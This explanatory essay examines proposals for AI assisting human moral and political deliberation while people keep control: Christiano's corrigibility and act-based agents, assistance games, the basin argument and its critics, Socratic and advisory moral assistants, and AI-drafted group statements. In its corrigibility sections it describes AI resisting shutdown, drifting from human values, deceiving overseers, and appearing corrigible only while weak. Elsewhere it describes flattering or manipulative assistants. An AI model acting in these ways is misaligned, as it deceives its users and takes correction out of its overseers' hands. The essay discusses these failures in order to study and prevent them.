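# Humans remaining in charge while AI assists their moral and political deliberation

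## The proposal and where it comes from

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Most of it concerns the systems themselves, but a smaller body of writing asks what people should do with aligned systems once they have them, and who should then settle contested moral and political questions. One proposal is that AI systems should help their users learn, argue, reflect and reach agreements, while the users go on making the decisions. An AI may be far better than any person at finding evidence or drafting a law, but people would still judge whether the law is good.

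The fullest source for this proposal is a set of essays by Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher. He wrote them for other purposes and never set the proposal out as a single plan, so its parts are spread across them. In all of them, he is concerned with protecting deliberation, which means thinking, learning and talking with others to work out what to want and what to do.

### A corrigible assistant

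Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) opens with a list of things he would like AI systems to help him do: find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes; stay informed about what the AI is doing; make better decisions and clarify his preferences; acquire resources and stay in effective control of them; and ensure that his AI systems go on doing all this. Christiano calls an AI with these properties corrigible, deliberately broadening a word that other researchers had mostly used for narrow behaviors such as respecting an off-switch. Corrigibility in this broad sense is an AI's disposition to keep people informed, accept correction and leave them in effective control.

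The item about clarifying preferences matters most for moral questions. Someone who needs to clarify her preferences does not yet know what she wants, so an assistant has to help her work out her goals rather than look them up and pursue them. The rest of the list requires the assistant to keep her informed and in control throughout.

A year later, Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defined a companion idea, now known as intent alignment. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns only the AI's motive. If the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, it is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral error. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it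 more aligned.

Christiano therefore separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of figuring out what is right. He still counts clarifying preferences as part of the AI's job. To decide whether to ask H about apples and oranges, the AI should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying H would find the question.

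He also concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise." It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he finds "what H wants" even more problematic. That second phrase is hardest to apply in moral deliberation. Someone buying fruit has a preference for the assistant to discover, but someone making up her mind about euthanasia may have several conflicting preferences and may form a new one while talking to the assistant.

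### How an act-based agent works

Christiano's approach to corrigibility relies on a design he calls an act-based agent, an AI that chooses each action by what its overseer would want now and has no long-term goal of its own. In *Act based agents*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, he uses chess to show how this differs from pursuing a distant goal. A player might prefer a particular move because castling looks good. He might also care about keeping his bishop, winning the game, earning respect for his research team, or living a fulfilling life. Futurists have usually imagined a powerful AI that starts from a distant outcome and calculates backwards, whereas an act-based agent is guided by preferences about the immediate action, like the player's preference for a particular move.

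In one version, the agent predicts, for each possible action, how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" It takes the action with the best predicted answer, then repeats the process. If the overseer presses the off-button, the agent can carry on or shut down. The overseer evidently prefers the shutdown, so the agent shuts down. *Corrigibility* stresses that this requires no special mechanism. The agent shuts down without having received evidence that its plans were bad, and no designer has had to balance its incentives so that it will tolerate being stopped.

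An agent with a fixed goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has a reason to resist shutdown, because a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that almost all AI systems would likewise protect their goals from modification. Christiano treats act-based agents as an exception, because they act on the overseer's preferences, including preferences about whether they protect their goals.

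Christiano handles deception in the same way. If an action would work by misleading the user, the agent only has to predict that the user would object. Christiano thinks an AI able to devise a deception should also be able to make this prediction, because judging whether someone is being misled takes less skill than misleading them. He sets aside, in a parenthesis, the question of how reliable such predictions are in situations unlike those in training, and his critics have since concentrated on that question.

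Christiano has since explained that "what its overseer would want now" refers to preferences on reflection. A user's passing wishes would not protect her, because she often cannot tell at a given moment whether she is still in control. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, a short note by a reader of his work, describes these preferences as what a person would choose for the near future after thinking at length. In the note's example, the chess program AlphaZero has a long-term preference to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network immediately proposes, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after a very long search.

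The drawback of this repair is that the agent now acts on a guess about conclusions the user has not yet reached, and on a moral question she cannot easily check that guess. The arrangement stays modest because the agent only has to guess whether she would want to see a counter-argument next, not what she will finally conclude.

Another limit, which Christiano admits on Arbital, is that these agents have only as much foresight as their users. The AI can act wisely only if the user is wise and roughly its intellectual peer. He thinks this may be realistic, because the user can get help from other act-based agents, take days over a decision that an AI makes in seconds, and delegate to people she trusts. If people cannot understand how an action serves their goals, the AI does not take it. Christiano expected the arrangement to serve, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times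 more capable than it was when he wrote.

### Correction that depends on shared values

An AI might also accept correction because it shares people's values and calculates that correction serves those values. Christiano thinks this kind of corrigibility is fragile, since a slight difference in values would turn the AI and its overseer into adversaries.

The standard case is the assistance game, a design from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The AI tries to maximize a person's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, which it does not know and must infer from what the person does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a simplified version. The AI has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches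 for the off-switch, which is strong evidence against the blue theory. If the AI picks one of the two remaining theories, it has an even chance of being right, and if it makes half of each product, it gets half the possible value for certain. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they really want. This is better than guessing if their goals and the AI's true goal are at least 50 percent correlated. With a great many theories instead of two, a tiny correlation is enough, so the AI accepts the shutdown.

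Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization of the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, pointed out that the AI can also refuse to stop, keep studying people until it has no uncertainty left about their values, and then act on what it has learned. By its own standards, this is its best option. If its method of inference is slightly off, it will end up pursuing values that differ from human ones by 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and it will have no more reason to listen to people. Russell disagreed and maintained that the AI would still let people shut it off.

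Even if Russell is right about his own design, Christiano would have reason not to want deference to depend on uncertainty, which runs out. An act-based agent that knew everything about its overseer would still stop when the overseer pressed the off button, because the overseer would still want it to stop. This matters in moral deliberation because people often revise their moral views, and an assistant that defers only while it is unsure of a person's values has reason to stop deferring once it takes her view to be settled.

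### The basin argument

The proposal can work only if engineers don't have to build a corrigible AI perfectly at the first attempt, and Christiano argues that they don't. AI systems will increasingly help to design their successors, and an agent will ordinarily build successors that share its own preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of what people want, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its *overseer's* preferences, even where it misunderstands them. A rough understanding of those preferences is enough for it to recognize that the overseer would want its understanding improved. It therefore helps to find and correct its own errors, and the next version starts closer to what the overseer wants.

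Christiano calls this "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes," because an AI that starts anywhere within the basin would move toward such outcomes. Arbital similarly describes a crater of "good enough" behaviors around the right one. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not want it to kill them, and almost any interpretation of human wishes in the right neighborhood will lead it to ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her.

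If the argument holds, designers don't have to settle ethics before they build the AI. Christiano writes that "we don't need to build an agent which exactly shares humanity's values." People could keep debating those values, with the AI's help, for as long as they need.

He claims less for the argument than its reputation suggests. He calls it a simplification and "not at all formal." He grants that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training gives no protection if the learning is unreliable.

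### Objections from Yudkowsky and Harms

Yudkowsky agrees that corrigibility might have a simple core. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes what such a core might look like, with an agent that treats itself as unfinished and defers to something outside itself. But he doubts that training would ever produce it. He has compared deference to a fixed belief that 51 is a prime number. A mind could in principle keep that belief, but it would conflict with everything else the mind learned about arithmetic, and would become harder to keep as the mind got better at reasoning. An AI might therefore seem corrigible while it was weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle after becoming more intelligent. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which draws on the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues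 that corrigibility gets harder to train as AIs get smarter, even though it is meant to hold up in new conditions.

In a postscript to *Corrigibility*, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky pictures corrigibility as a principle that the AI examines. Christiano expects people to supervise the individual steps of the AI's reasoning, so that corrigibility shapes how it reasons and is never a separate rule for it to reconsider. This is a fair answer to the picture of a single brittle rule, but it leaves open whether habits that people can supervise in a weak system will survive in a strong one, and he offers no proof that they will. He later argued for a better than one-in-three chance that alignment methods, once they work, keep working as AI improves, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90 percent confident that they would not.

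Another of Yudkowsky's objections concerns users who rely on many AI helpers to keep up with a powerful AI. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he argues that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. If many limited agents each handle a small piece of a problem and none of them understands the result, their good intentions cannot guide it. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy," after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding a word. Christiano accepts the general point. He plans to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimizing, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. Whether anyone can do this is an empirical question, and he proposed experiments to settle it. The worry also applies to ordinary research, where a hundred assistants could each summarize one medical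 study honestly and still produce a report that nobody has understood as a whole.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, is a more sympathetic critic. In 2024 he proposed training AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, and used the basin argument to explain why a near miss might be safe. In 2025 he withdrew the metaphor. He now argues that an AI can behave almost corrigibly even though its design is far from corrigible. Small adjustments might not be enough to get from "hard to provoke into bad behavior" to "fully corrigible." That might require a different architecture, and a redesign on that scale could push the system out of the basin. Harms also found that his mathematical definition of a user's power would have rewarded an AI for making the world as bad as possible, an error his readers had also missed. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than the full set of human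 values, because a near miss might be recoverable.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) uses a cargo ship to illustrate the problem with testing. The builders can test their ship only on a lake, but it must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix the leaks and drag that show up on the lake, but they can allow for the stresses of the storm only if they have a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For AI, the storm corresponds to the point at which a system has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own situation. Engineers have no comparable theory for that change, and the AI would also be guessing. The essay concludes that building advanced AI by trial and repair is almost guaranteed to fail.

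The critics do not refute the claim that a truly corrigible AI would help to fix itself, but they deny that engineers could tell whether they had built one. The proposal therefore depends on a demanding technical success that its author regards as uncertain.

### AI systems that would decide for people

The main alternative is to aim for an AI that does not need correction. Astral Codex Ten describes a sovereign AI as one so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it. It acts on its own view of what is good, and people cannot overrule it. It treats a person's command only as evidence of what that person wants.

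The best-known version of this ambition is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree. The idea is attractive because people vote while tired, misinformed and frightened, and an AI that could calculate their informed wishes would avoid those problems.

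Somebody must first choose the rules of the calculation: which of a person's wishes count, what counts as knowing more, and how much disagreement is too much. If those rules are wrong and the AI is sovereign, nobody can change them. Christiano's proposal leaves these questions to people and lets them revise their answers, but the process moves only as fast as people do and is subject to their faults. He expects people to hand over responsibility to AI systems one day, but not as soon as they can build them.

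### A referendum on assisted dying

By 2021 Christiano was describing intent alignment as one step towards the broader goal of keeping deliberation separate from competition for money, power and influence. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. He called that one of the worst single losses, but still a minority of the ways in which humanity falls short of its potential.

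An imaginary case helps show what alignment leaves undone. A country is about to hold a binding referendum on whether doctors may help terminally ill adults to die. Beforehand, a citizens' assembly (people chosen by lot to study a public question and make recommendations) meets over several months and publishes its advice. Its members use AI assistants to read the medical evidence, test arguments and look for wording that most of them can accept. Voters at home and the two campaigns also have assistants.

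Under Christiano's proposal, the citizens' votes decide the law. A sovereign AI would make that decision itself. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would estimate what the citizens would choose if they knew more, using their actual votes as one clue among many.

A voter who nursed her father through a slow death might not know how to vote. Her AI assistant has to find out whether she wants a recommendation, the best case for each side, or help in seeing what exactly troubles her. This evening she may want to hear that her first reaction was right, but after a month's thought she might wish she had heard the objections. The manager of one campaign has an equally aligned assistant, and he wants to win. Harms accepts that a corrigible AI should obey even its principal's order to build a bioweapon, after checking repeatedly that he understands what he is asking. The side that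 bought more persuasion could therefore win even if every assistant in the country were aligned and corrigible.

The proposal needs more than aligned assistants to work in this country. Their help must also improve people's reasoning, so that the voter understands more of the evidence and of her own reasons. A flattering assistant would make her more confident without improving her understanding of either.

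The AI's help must also not decide the outcome. If a popular assistant leans slightly towards yes, it moves many votes in that direction, even if no one intended it. This condition is in tension with the demand for better reasoning, because good help also changes minds.

Christiano's design assumes that users may take days to follow what an AI does in seconds. If a government called the vote in three weeks, the assembly would be signing a report it had not been able to examine.

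Finally, institutions have to keep the decision binding. An off-switch gives control to whoever holds it, and voters do not hold the switch on the health ministry's AI systems. If they vote no, somebody with the power to enforce the vote has to make sure that the ministry and its AI systems comply.

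## How AI can help one person think through a moral question

The voter who nursed her father has an assistant that tries to do what she wants, but she has not yet decided what that is. Philosophers and designers have proposed several ways for an AI to help someone in her position. Many of these proposals draw on reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. As *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) summarizes it, a person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases and revises one or the other until they no longer conflict.

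Suppose the voter believes that people should decide how their own lives end, but also that a doctor should refuse to help a healthy 25-year-old man who wants to die after a divorce. She can't hold both views as they stand. She might limit her principle to people who are already dying, but that would exclude a woman with an incurable and very painful illness who could live for another twenty years. She might instead limit it to wishes that have lasted for a year, but then the young man would qualify if he still wanted to die a year later. Or she could change her mind about the young man. She keeps revising her views until she has a principle whose results she can accept.

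A wider form of the method brings in background theories. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes these as beliefs that affect how plausible a principle is and rest on evidence largely independent of the moral views they help to test. A principle about dying people, for instance, depends on how well doctors can predict when a patient will die. If their predictions are poor, the voter has a reason to revise the principle. An AI can read the medical research much faster than she can, and it can produce cases that challenge her principle on request. The designs differ mainly in how much of the comparing and revising they leave to her.

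### An advisor that applies her principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed software that would tell people what they ought to do by their own standards. People often fall short of principles they already hold. For example, someone who cares about the environment might drop a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know which materials the bin takes.

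The user begins by giving the advisor her moral criteria. If she has no worked-out theory, the advisor can ask what she thinks is right in various situations and infer rules from her answers. She can also choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts have prepared. The advisor then collects the relevant facts, compares the options with her criteria and returns the one that fits best. It can also rank the others. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an implementation that uses several language models together.

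Giubilini and Savulescu modeled the advisor on the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth used to explain what moral statements mean. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. The artificial advisor would also be impartial and consistent, but it would tell users only what they ought to do given their own principles, not what is right for everyone.

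The voter might tell the advisor that she cares most about relieving pointless suffering, then about people's control over their own lives, and then about protecting patients who feel they are a burden. The advisor would read the bill, study what happened in countries with similar laws, and estimate how the bill would affect each of her concerns. It might answer that a yes vote best fits her ranking, but that a no vote would fit better if she put protecting those patients first.

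She uses her own judgment at the beginning, when she chooses and ranks the principles, and at the end, when she can reject the answer. She might recoil from the yes because her father asked to die on his bad days but made plans for the summer on his good ones. She could then add a principle about how settled a wish has to be, and ask again. Giubilini and Savulescu expect this and consider it one of the design's strengths. In their example, a person asks for utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total well-being, and is told to give away half her income. That person might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and look for another theory.

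The voter has much less to do in between, because the advisor answers questions that are as much moral as factual while it evaluates the options. For example, whether the bill protects patients who feel they are a burden depends on what counts as pressure and how much of it a law may allow.

A ranking of values also leaves many decisions open, because the same value can support opposite choices. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favor and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite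 option. Participants chose the third advisor most often, in 40 percent of cases, which was about eight percentage points more than the first.

People who ask for advice may therefore want more than their own conclusion repeated back. But the researchers inferred each person's favored option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have picked the dissenting advisor because they agreed with it. The study also measured which advisor people preferred, and people don't necessarily reason better with the advisor they prefer.

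The advisor might not answer questions about assisted dying at all. A consistently cruel person can reach reflective equilibrium too, so Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to program some basic filters. One of their examples is a filter that stops the advisor from giving advice about killing people. They accept that killing is occasionally justified, but they think such cases are rare and that users can decide them without help. The referendum is partly about whether helping a dying patient to die counts as killing, so the experts would have to take a side on that question to decide whether the filter applied.

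### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that the artificial advisor leaves its user too passive. She doesn't need to understand how her values lead to its recommendation, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. She could change her list of values at any time, but they doubt she would once a machine she trusted had started giving her answers based on it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change, and that people don't always recognize the values they hold.

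The alternative that Lara and Deckers propose is a Socratic assistant. The user states a view, the assistant questions it, and she revises it until she is satisfied. She has "the first and the final word." The assistant draws on scientific databases, dictionaries, and the work of experts in ethics and argument, and it makes six kinds of check. If the voter began by saying that she will vote yes because nobody should have to die as her father did, it might ask her questions like these:

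| What the assistant checks | What it might ask the voter |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Would your father have met the bill's definition of terminal illness? |
| Meaning of words | You call his death undignified. Do you mean the pain, the dependence on others, or something else? |
| Logic | You want people to control their own deaths, but you would refuse a healthy man of 25. What is the difference? |
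| Ethical plausibility | The present law forbids what you support. Why do you think it is wrong? |
| Personal limitations | You slept for four hours last night. Do you want to settle this now? |
| Carrying out the decision | You will be abroad on polling day. Do you know how to vote by post? |

The assistant gives no verdict, so she has to use her own judgment. She may still answer yes and realize that the months of dependence troubled her more than the pain. She may also end the evening less certain than when she began, after doing far more work than the advisor would have asked of her.

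The question about the present law is hard to ask neutrally. Lara and Deckers don't want the assistant to favor the law or common opinion, but they want it to point out when a user departs from them. In this country, it would challenge people voting yes for departing from the law, but not those voting no. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, observe that this check moves towards substantive moral content, even though the design presents it as neutral information.

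Similar teaching software already existed. Lara and Deckers describe an early program about Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop the painful treatment his doctors had imposed. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time it asked users whether they would grant his request to die, then presented information and perspectives that might make them reconsider.

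Lara and Deckers also had a philosophical reason to withhold a verdict, because they doubt that any computer can make a moral judgment. They imagine a man who has always eaten mussels and who finds some unknown animals that look like them. If the animals spoke to him just before he boiled them, he might think again, whereas a computer would apply whatever criteria its designers had fixed. This argument is weaker now, because current language models respond to many details that nobody listed in advance. But the case for having the machine question the user doesn't depend on it, because even if the machine's verdicts were excellent, a user who simply received them would get little practice at reaching her own.

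Lara later expanded the design into a conversational program, SocrAI, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. An ordinary chatbot can now do much of the same questioning if the user asks.

### Help over weeks and months

The voter has months before the referendum, and an assistant could work with her throughout. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI, outlines five tools called "angels-on-the-shoulder." All are meant to help people make decisions they would still endorse later. One chooses what appears in a person's feeds, another teaches her a subject, and another briefs her on a decision. A fourth, the "guardian angel," interrupts when she is about to do something she might regret.

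The fifth tool, reflection scaffolding, works like a coach and bears most directly on moral questions. It can read the user's journal, voice notes and calendar, and it builds a map of her psychology that stays encrypted on her device. If she allows it, it also watches her on video for emotional reactions. She and the AI agree on the kind of support she wants. In conversation, the AI does most of its thinking out of sight and lets her do most of the talking, adding a question or objection when it guesses one would help. It plans small experiments with her, checks in afterwards, and refers her to an expert if it detects a mental health crisis.

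Forethought wants the coach to help people separate what they want from what they think they should want. The voter might discover that she means to vote yes mainly because she feels she owes it to her father. The briefing tool could summarize the evidence from other countries, give a confidence level for each point, and let her see more detail on the parts she doubts.

These features would also make a bad version dangerous, because a system that can detect when she is tired and what moves her can also find when she is easiest to persuade. Forethought warns of "fallen angels" that constrain or manipulate people's choices. It also acknowledges that people can fully endorse decisions that are bad for the world.

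In *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026), the user interacts with the AI less directly. She writes out her position, and a program called the Socratic Guide lists questions about the gaps and assumptions in it. She cannot reply to the questions, only revise her text. Another program draws a diagram of her claims and shows which of them still lack support. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested whether these programs improve people's reasoning.

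### Evidence from trials

Few experiments have tested this kind of help, and most of them concern public policy rather than personal moral choices. The largest recent trial, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), used a chatbot much like the Socratic assistant. In groups of three, without AI, 1,173 Americans discussed police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some of them spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked about their views, what they actually knew, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

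After the reflection stage, people who had used the chatbot reported a slightly better understanding of the other side's reasons than people in the other two conditions (by 0.16 to 0.17 standard deviations). Writing alone made people less sure that they understood the policy, which may be healthy, but it also left them with more extreme opinions than the video did. Thirty percent of the chatbot users changed their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 23 percent of the writers and 17 percent of the video watchers. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far, and most of the differences in their attitudes had disappeared.

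The chatbot users went on to have better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writers. The gain appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the same language model that had run the chatbot, although they checked its scores against another model and had people review a sample of 108 messages. The scores measured habits such as giving reasons and respecting counter-arguments, which a person can show while defending a bad conclusion.

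Small changes to an exercise can reverse its effect. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about political issues, 469 with a chatbot and 58 alone in an essay. Some defended their own opinion and others played devil's advocate. People who defended their own view against the chatbot scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on understanding the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay. Among devil's advocates, the chatbot users scored 0.53 standard deviations lower than the essay writers. A likely reason is that the chatbot always argued against the side the person took, so it gave devil's advocates arguments for their own opinions. With all conditions combined, the chatbot brought no benefit. The essay groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

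*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports an experiment on moral reasoning in discussion groups. The researchers scored how far people supported their claims with reasons or qualifications. Groups with a supportive AI teammate averaged 0.86, compared with 0.76 for groups without AI, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.18. Groups with a contrarian AI teammate averaged 0.77, which was not clearly different from having no AI. This is some evidence against designs that rely on challenging the user, though an assistant that asks questions may affect people differently from a teammate that argues.

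No trial seems to have measured whether people were satisfied, months later, with a moral decision an AI had helped them make. The closest evidence is about careers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomized trial, run first with students and then with a national sample, in which people reflected on their career plans in a ten-day program. Those who did this by talking with GPT-4o ended up less committed to their plans than those who wrote in a journal. The conversations may have revealed real problems with the plans or merely unsettled people. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial in which users were at first more satisfied with a chatbot than with a written questionnaire, but the difference was no longer significant by the follow-up. They were also rating the tool, and a person can like a tool but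 regret what she decided with it.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people may lose the ability to make moral judgments if they leave too many of them to machines. She calls this moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) summarizes the worry of Vallor and others that automation and deference to algorithms take away chances to practice noticing what matters morally, judging it wisely and taking responsibility. Lara and Deckers use the argument against machines that would make people's moral decisions for them, and they make a milder version of it against the artificial advisor.

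If citizens took every moral question to an AI advisor for ten years, they might no longer be able to tell whether its answer on an issue like assisted dying was any good. The proposal to keep people in charge relies on them to make that judgment.

There is little direct evidence that deskilling is happening. The scoping review found mostly conceptual work, along with a few systematic reviews and a classroom study that reported a modest effect. There is more evidence that people rely on AI for moral judgments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating or drug use was acceptable, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. They often adopted its standards without any moral reasoning of their own. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice can sway people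 even without reasons. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in people's values were still present two weeks later. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft survey of knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.

None of these findings shows that people had become worse at judging for themselves. The survey, for example, does not establish whether confidence in AI makes people think less or whether people who think less are quicker to trust it. People are also unwilling to hand over some decisions. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants turned down all three advisors in 12 percent of choices when they would only be consulting one, and in 38 percent when the advisor would act on their behalf.

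Lara and Deckers answer the worry about deskilling by arguing that an assistant can teach people to reason. Bhatia and colleagues borrow a distinction between complementary tools, which coach people and leave them more capable, and competitive tools, which do the task for people without building their skill. An assistant that asks the voter why she would refuse the 25-year-old man makes her practice the skill that Vallor fears she will lose.

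Moral judgment seems to improve with practice. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* reports a randomized trial of a four-week course that included discussion of dilemmas. Students who took it scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on ethical judgment about AI than students in ordinary coursework, and they kept part of the gain four weeks later. The course did not rely on an AI tutor, and a chatbot may not be essential for teaching moral concepts. *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* found that a chatbot and a reading exercise both taught such concepts better than passive exposure did.

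A trial with students of English as a foreign language suggests that the design of the AI matters. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* measured the rate of "harm-sensitive reasoning" in essays the students wrote on their own. With a specially designed ChatGPT exercise, the rate rose from 0.315 to 0.550 and was still 0.545 at a delayed test. With standard ChatGPT, it rose from 0.335 to 0.455, then fell to 0.370.

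Tests without the AI are important because people can perform well with a tool and learn nothing from it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's warning that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to be truly enhanced by it. The discussions in the trial by Li and colleagues also took place without AI, but soon after the chatbot session. Deskilling would more likely develop over years of everyday use, and none of these trials lasted that long.

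A questioning assistant can also train only people who are willing to use it. Forethought expects that some of the people who would gain the most will be among the least likely to try it, because their beliefs are already fixed. The voter may lose patience with the questions and ask the assistant to tell her how to vote.

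## How AI can help groups deliberate

Unlike a voter at home, who only has to make up her own mind, the members of the citizens' assembly have to publish joint advice on assisted dying. Some have nursed a dying parent, while others believe that no doctor should ever help a patient to die. A human mediator would hear each side, draft a statement, and revise it when people objected, which is manageable with five people but close to impossible with a thousand. Several research groups have therefore used a language model to write the drafts, and some hold a vote to choose among them.

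### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them in groups of five.

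*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for groups whose members never talk to one another. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts statements for the group. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The system then runs a simulated election among 16 drafts, using the predicted rankings, and keeps the winner. Four such elections produce the four statements that members see.

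The members rank these four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one. The members then write private criticisms of it. The models write new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

People therefore make the final choice, but only among drafts that the models have written and filtered. A member of the assembly might write that she wants the option of an assisted death for herself but fears what the law would mean for her disabled brother. The second model has to predict from her statement whether she would prefer a strict law to no law at all, and if the prediction is wrong, she may never see the draft she would have liked best. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay on the system, warns that the predictions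 may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

### How the election picks a draft

The choice of voting rule matters because majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose seven members of the assembly rank three drafts:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
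| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The members prefer draft A to draft B by five votes to two, and B to C by the same margin. But they prefer C to A by four votes to three, so every draft loses to one of the others.

The Habermas Machine resolves the circle with the Schulze method, which in effect sets aside the narrowest victory. The method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest victory. A beats B directly with five votes. The only chain from B back to A goes through C, and its strength is four, because B beats C with five votes and C beats A with four. A therefore ranks above B. A also ranks above C, because the chain from A to C through B has a strength of five, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of four. A wins the election.

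Four of the seven members would still have preferred C. Whichever draft won, some majority would have preferred another, and choosing A overrules the smallest such majority.

The Schulze method also prevents exact copies of a draft from splitting the vote. This is useful because a language model may write ten drafts that say nearly the same thing, and in an ordinary vote these would take support from one another.

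Chooi and colleagues object that the method favors majorities too much. Suppose four members rank three other drafts D-E-F and the remaining three rank them E-F-D. D wins because it beats each rival by four votes to three, but it is hard to call D common ground when three of the seven members rank it last.

They prefer a standard called the proportional veto core, which lets a minority block what it most dislikes. A coalition with 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it. In the example, the three members who dislike D make up 43 percent of the group, so they need to prefer more than 57 percent of the drafts to D. They prefer two of the three, so D is blocked. F is also blocked because everyone prefers E to it, which leaves E. With the circular rankings of A, B and C, the standard leaves only A, so the two rules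 agree in that case.

The way a voting method treats duplicates can also do harm. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them as a single option, and a slim majority that enjoys the insult can choose it. In their tests on preferences ChatGPT generated for imaginary voters, the Schulze method could pick statements that did badly by the veto standard. Statements that a language model wrote directly as common ground did well, provided the model was tuned to the population.

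### Results with real groups

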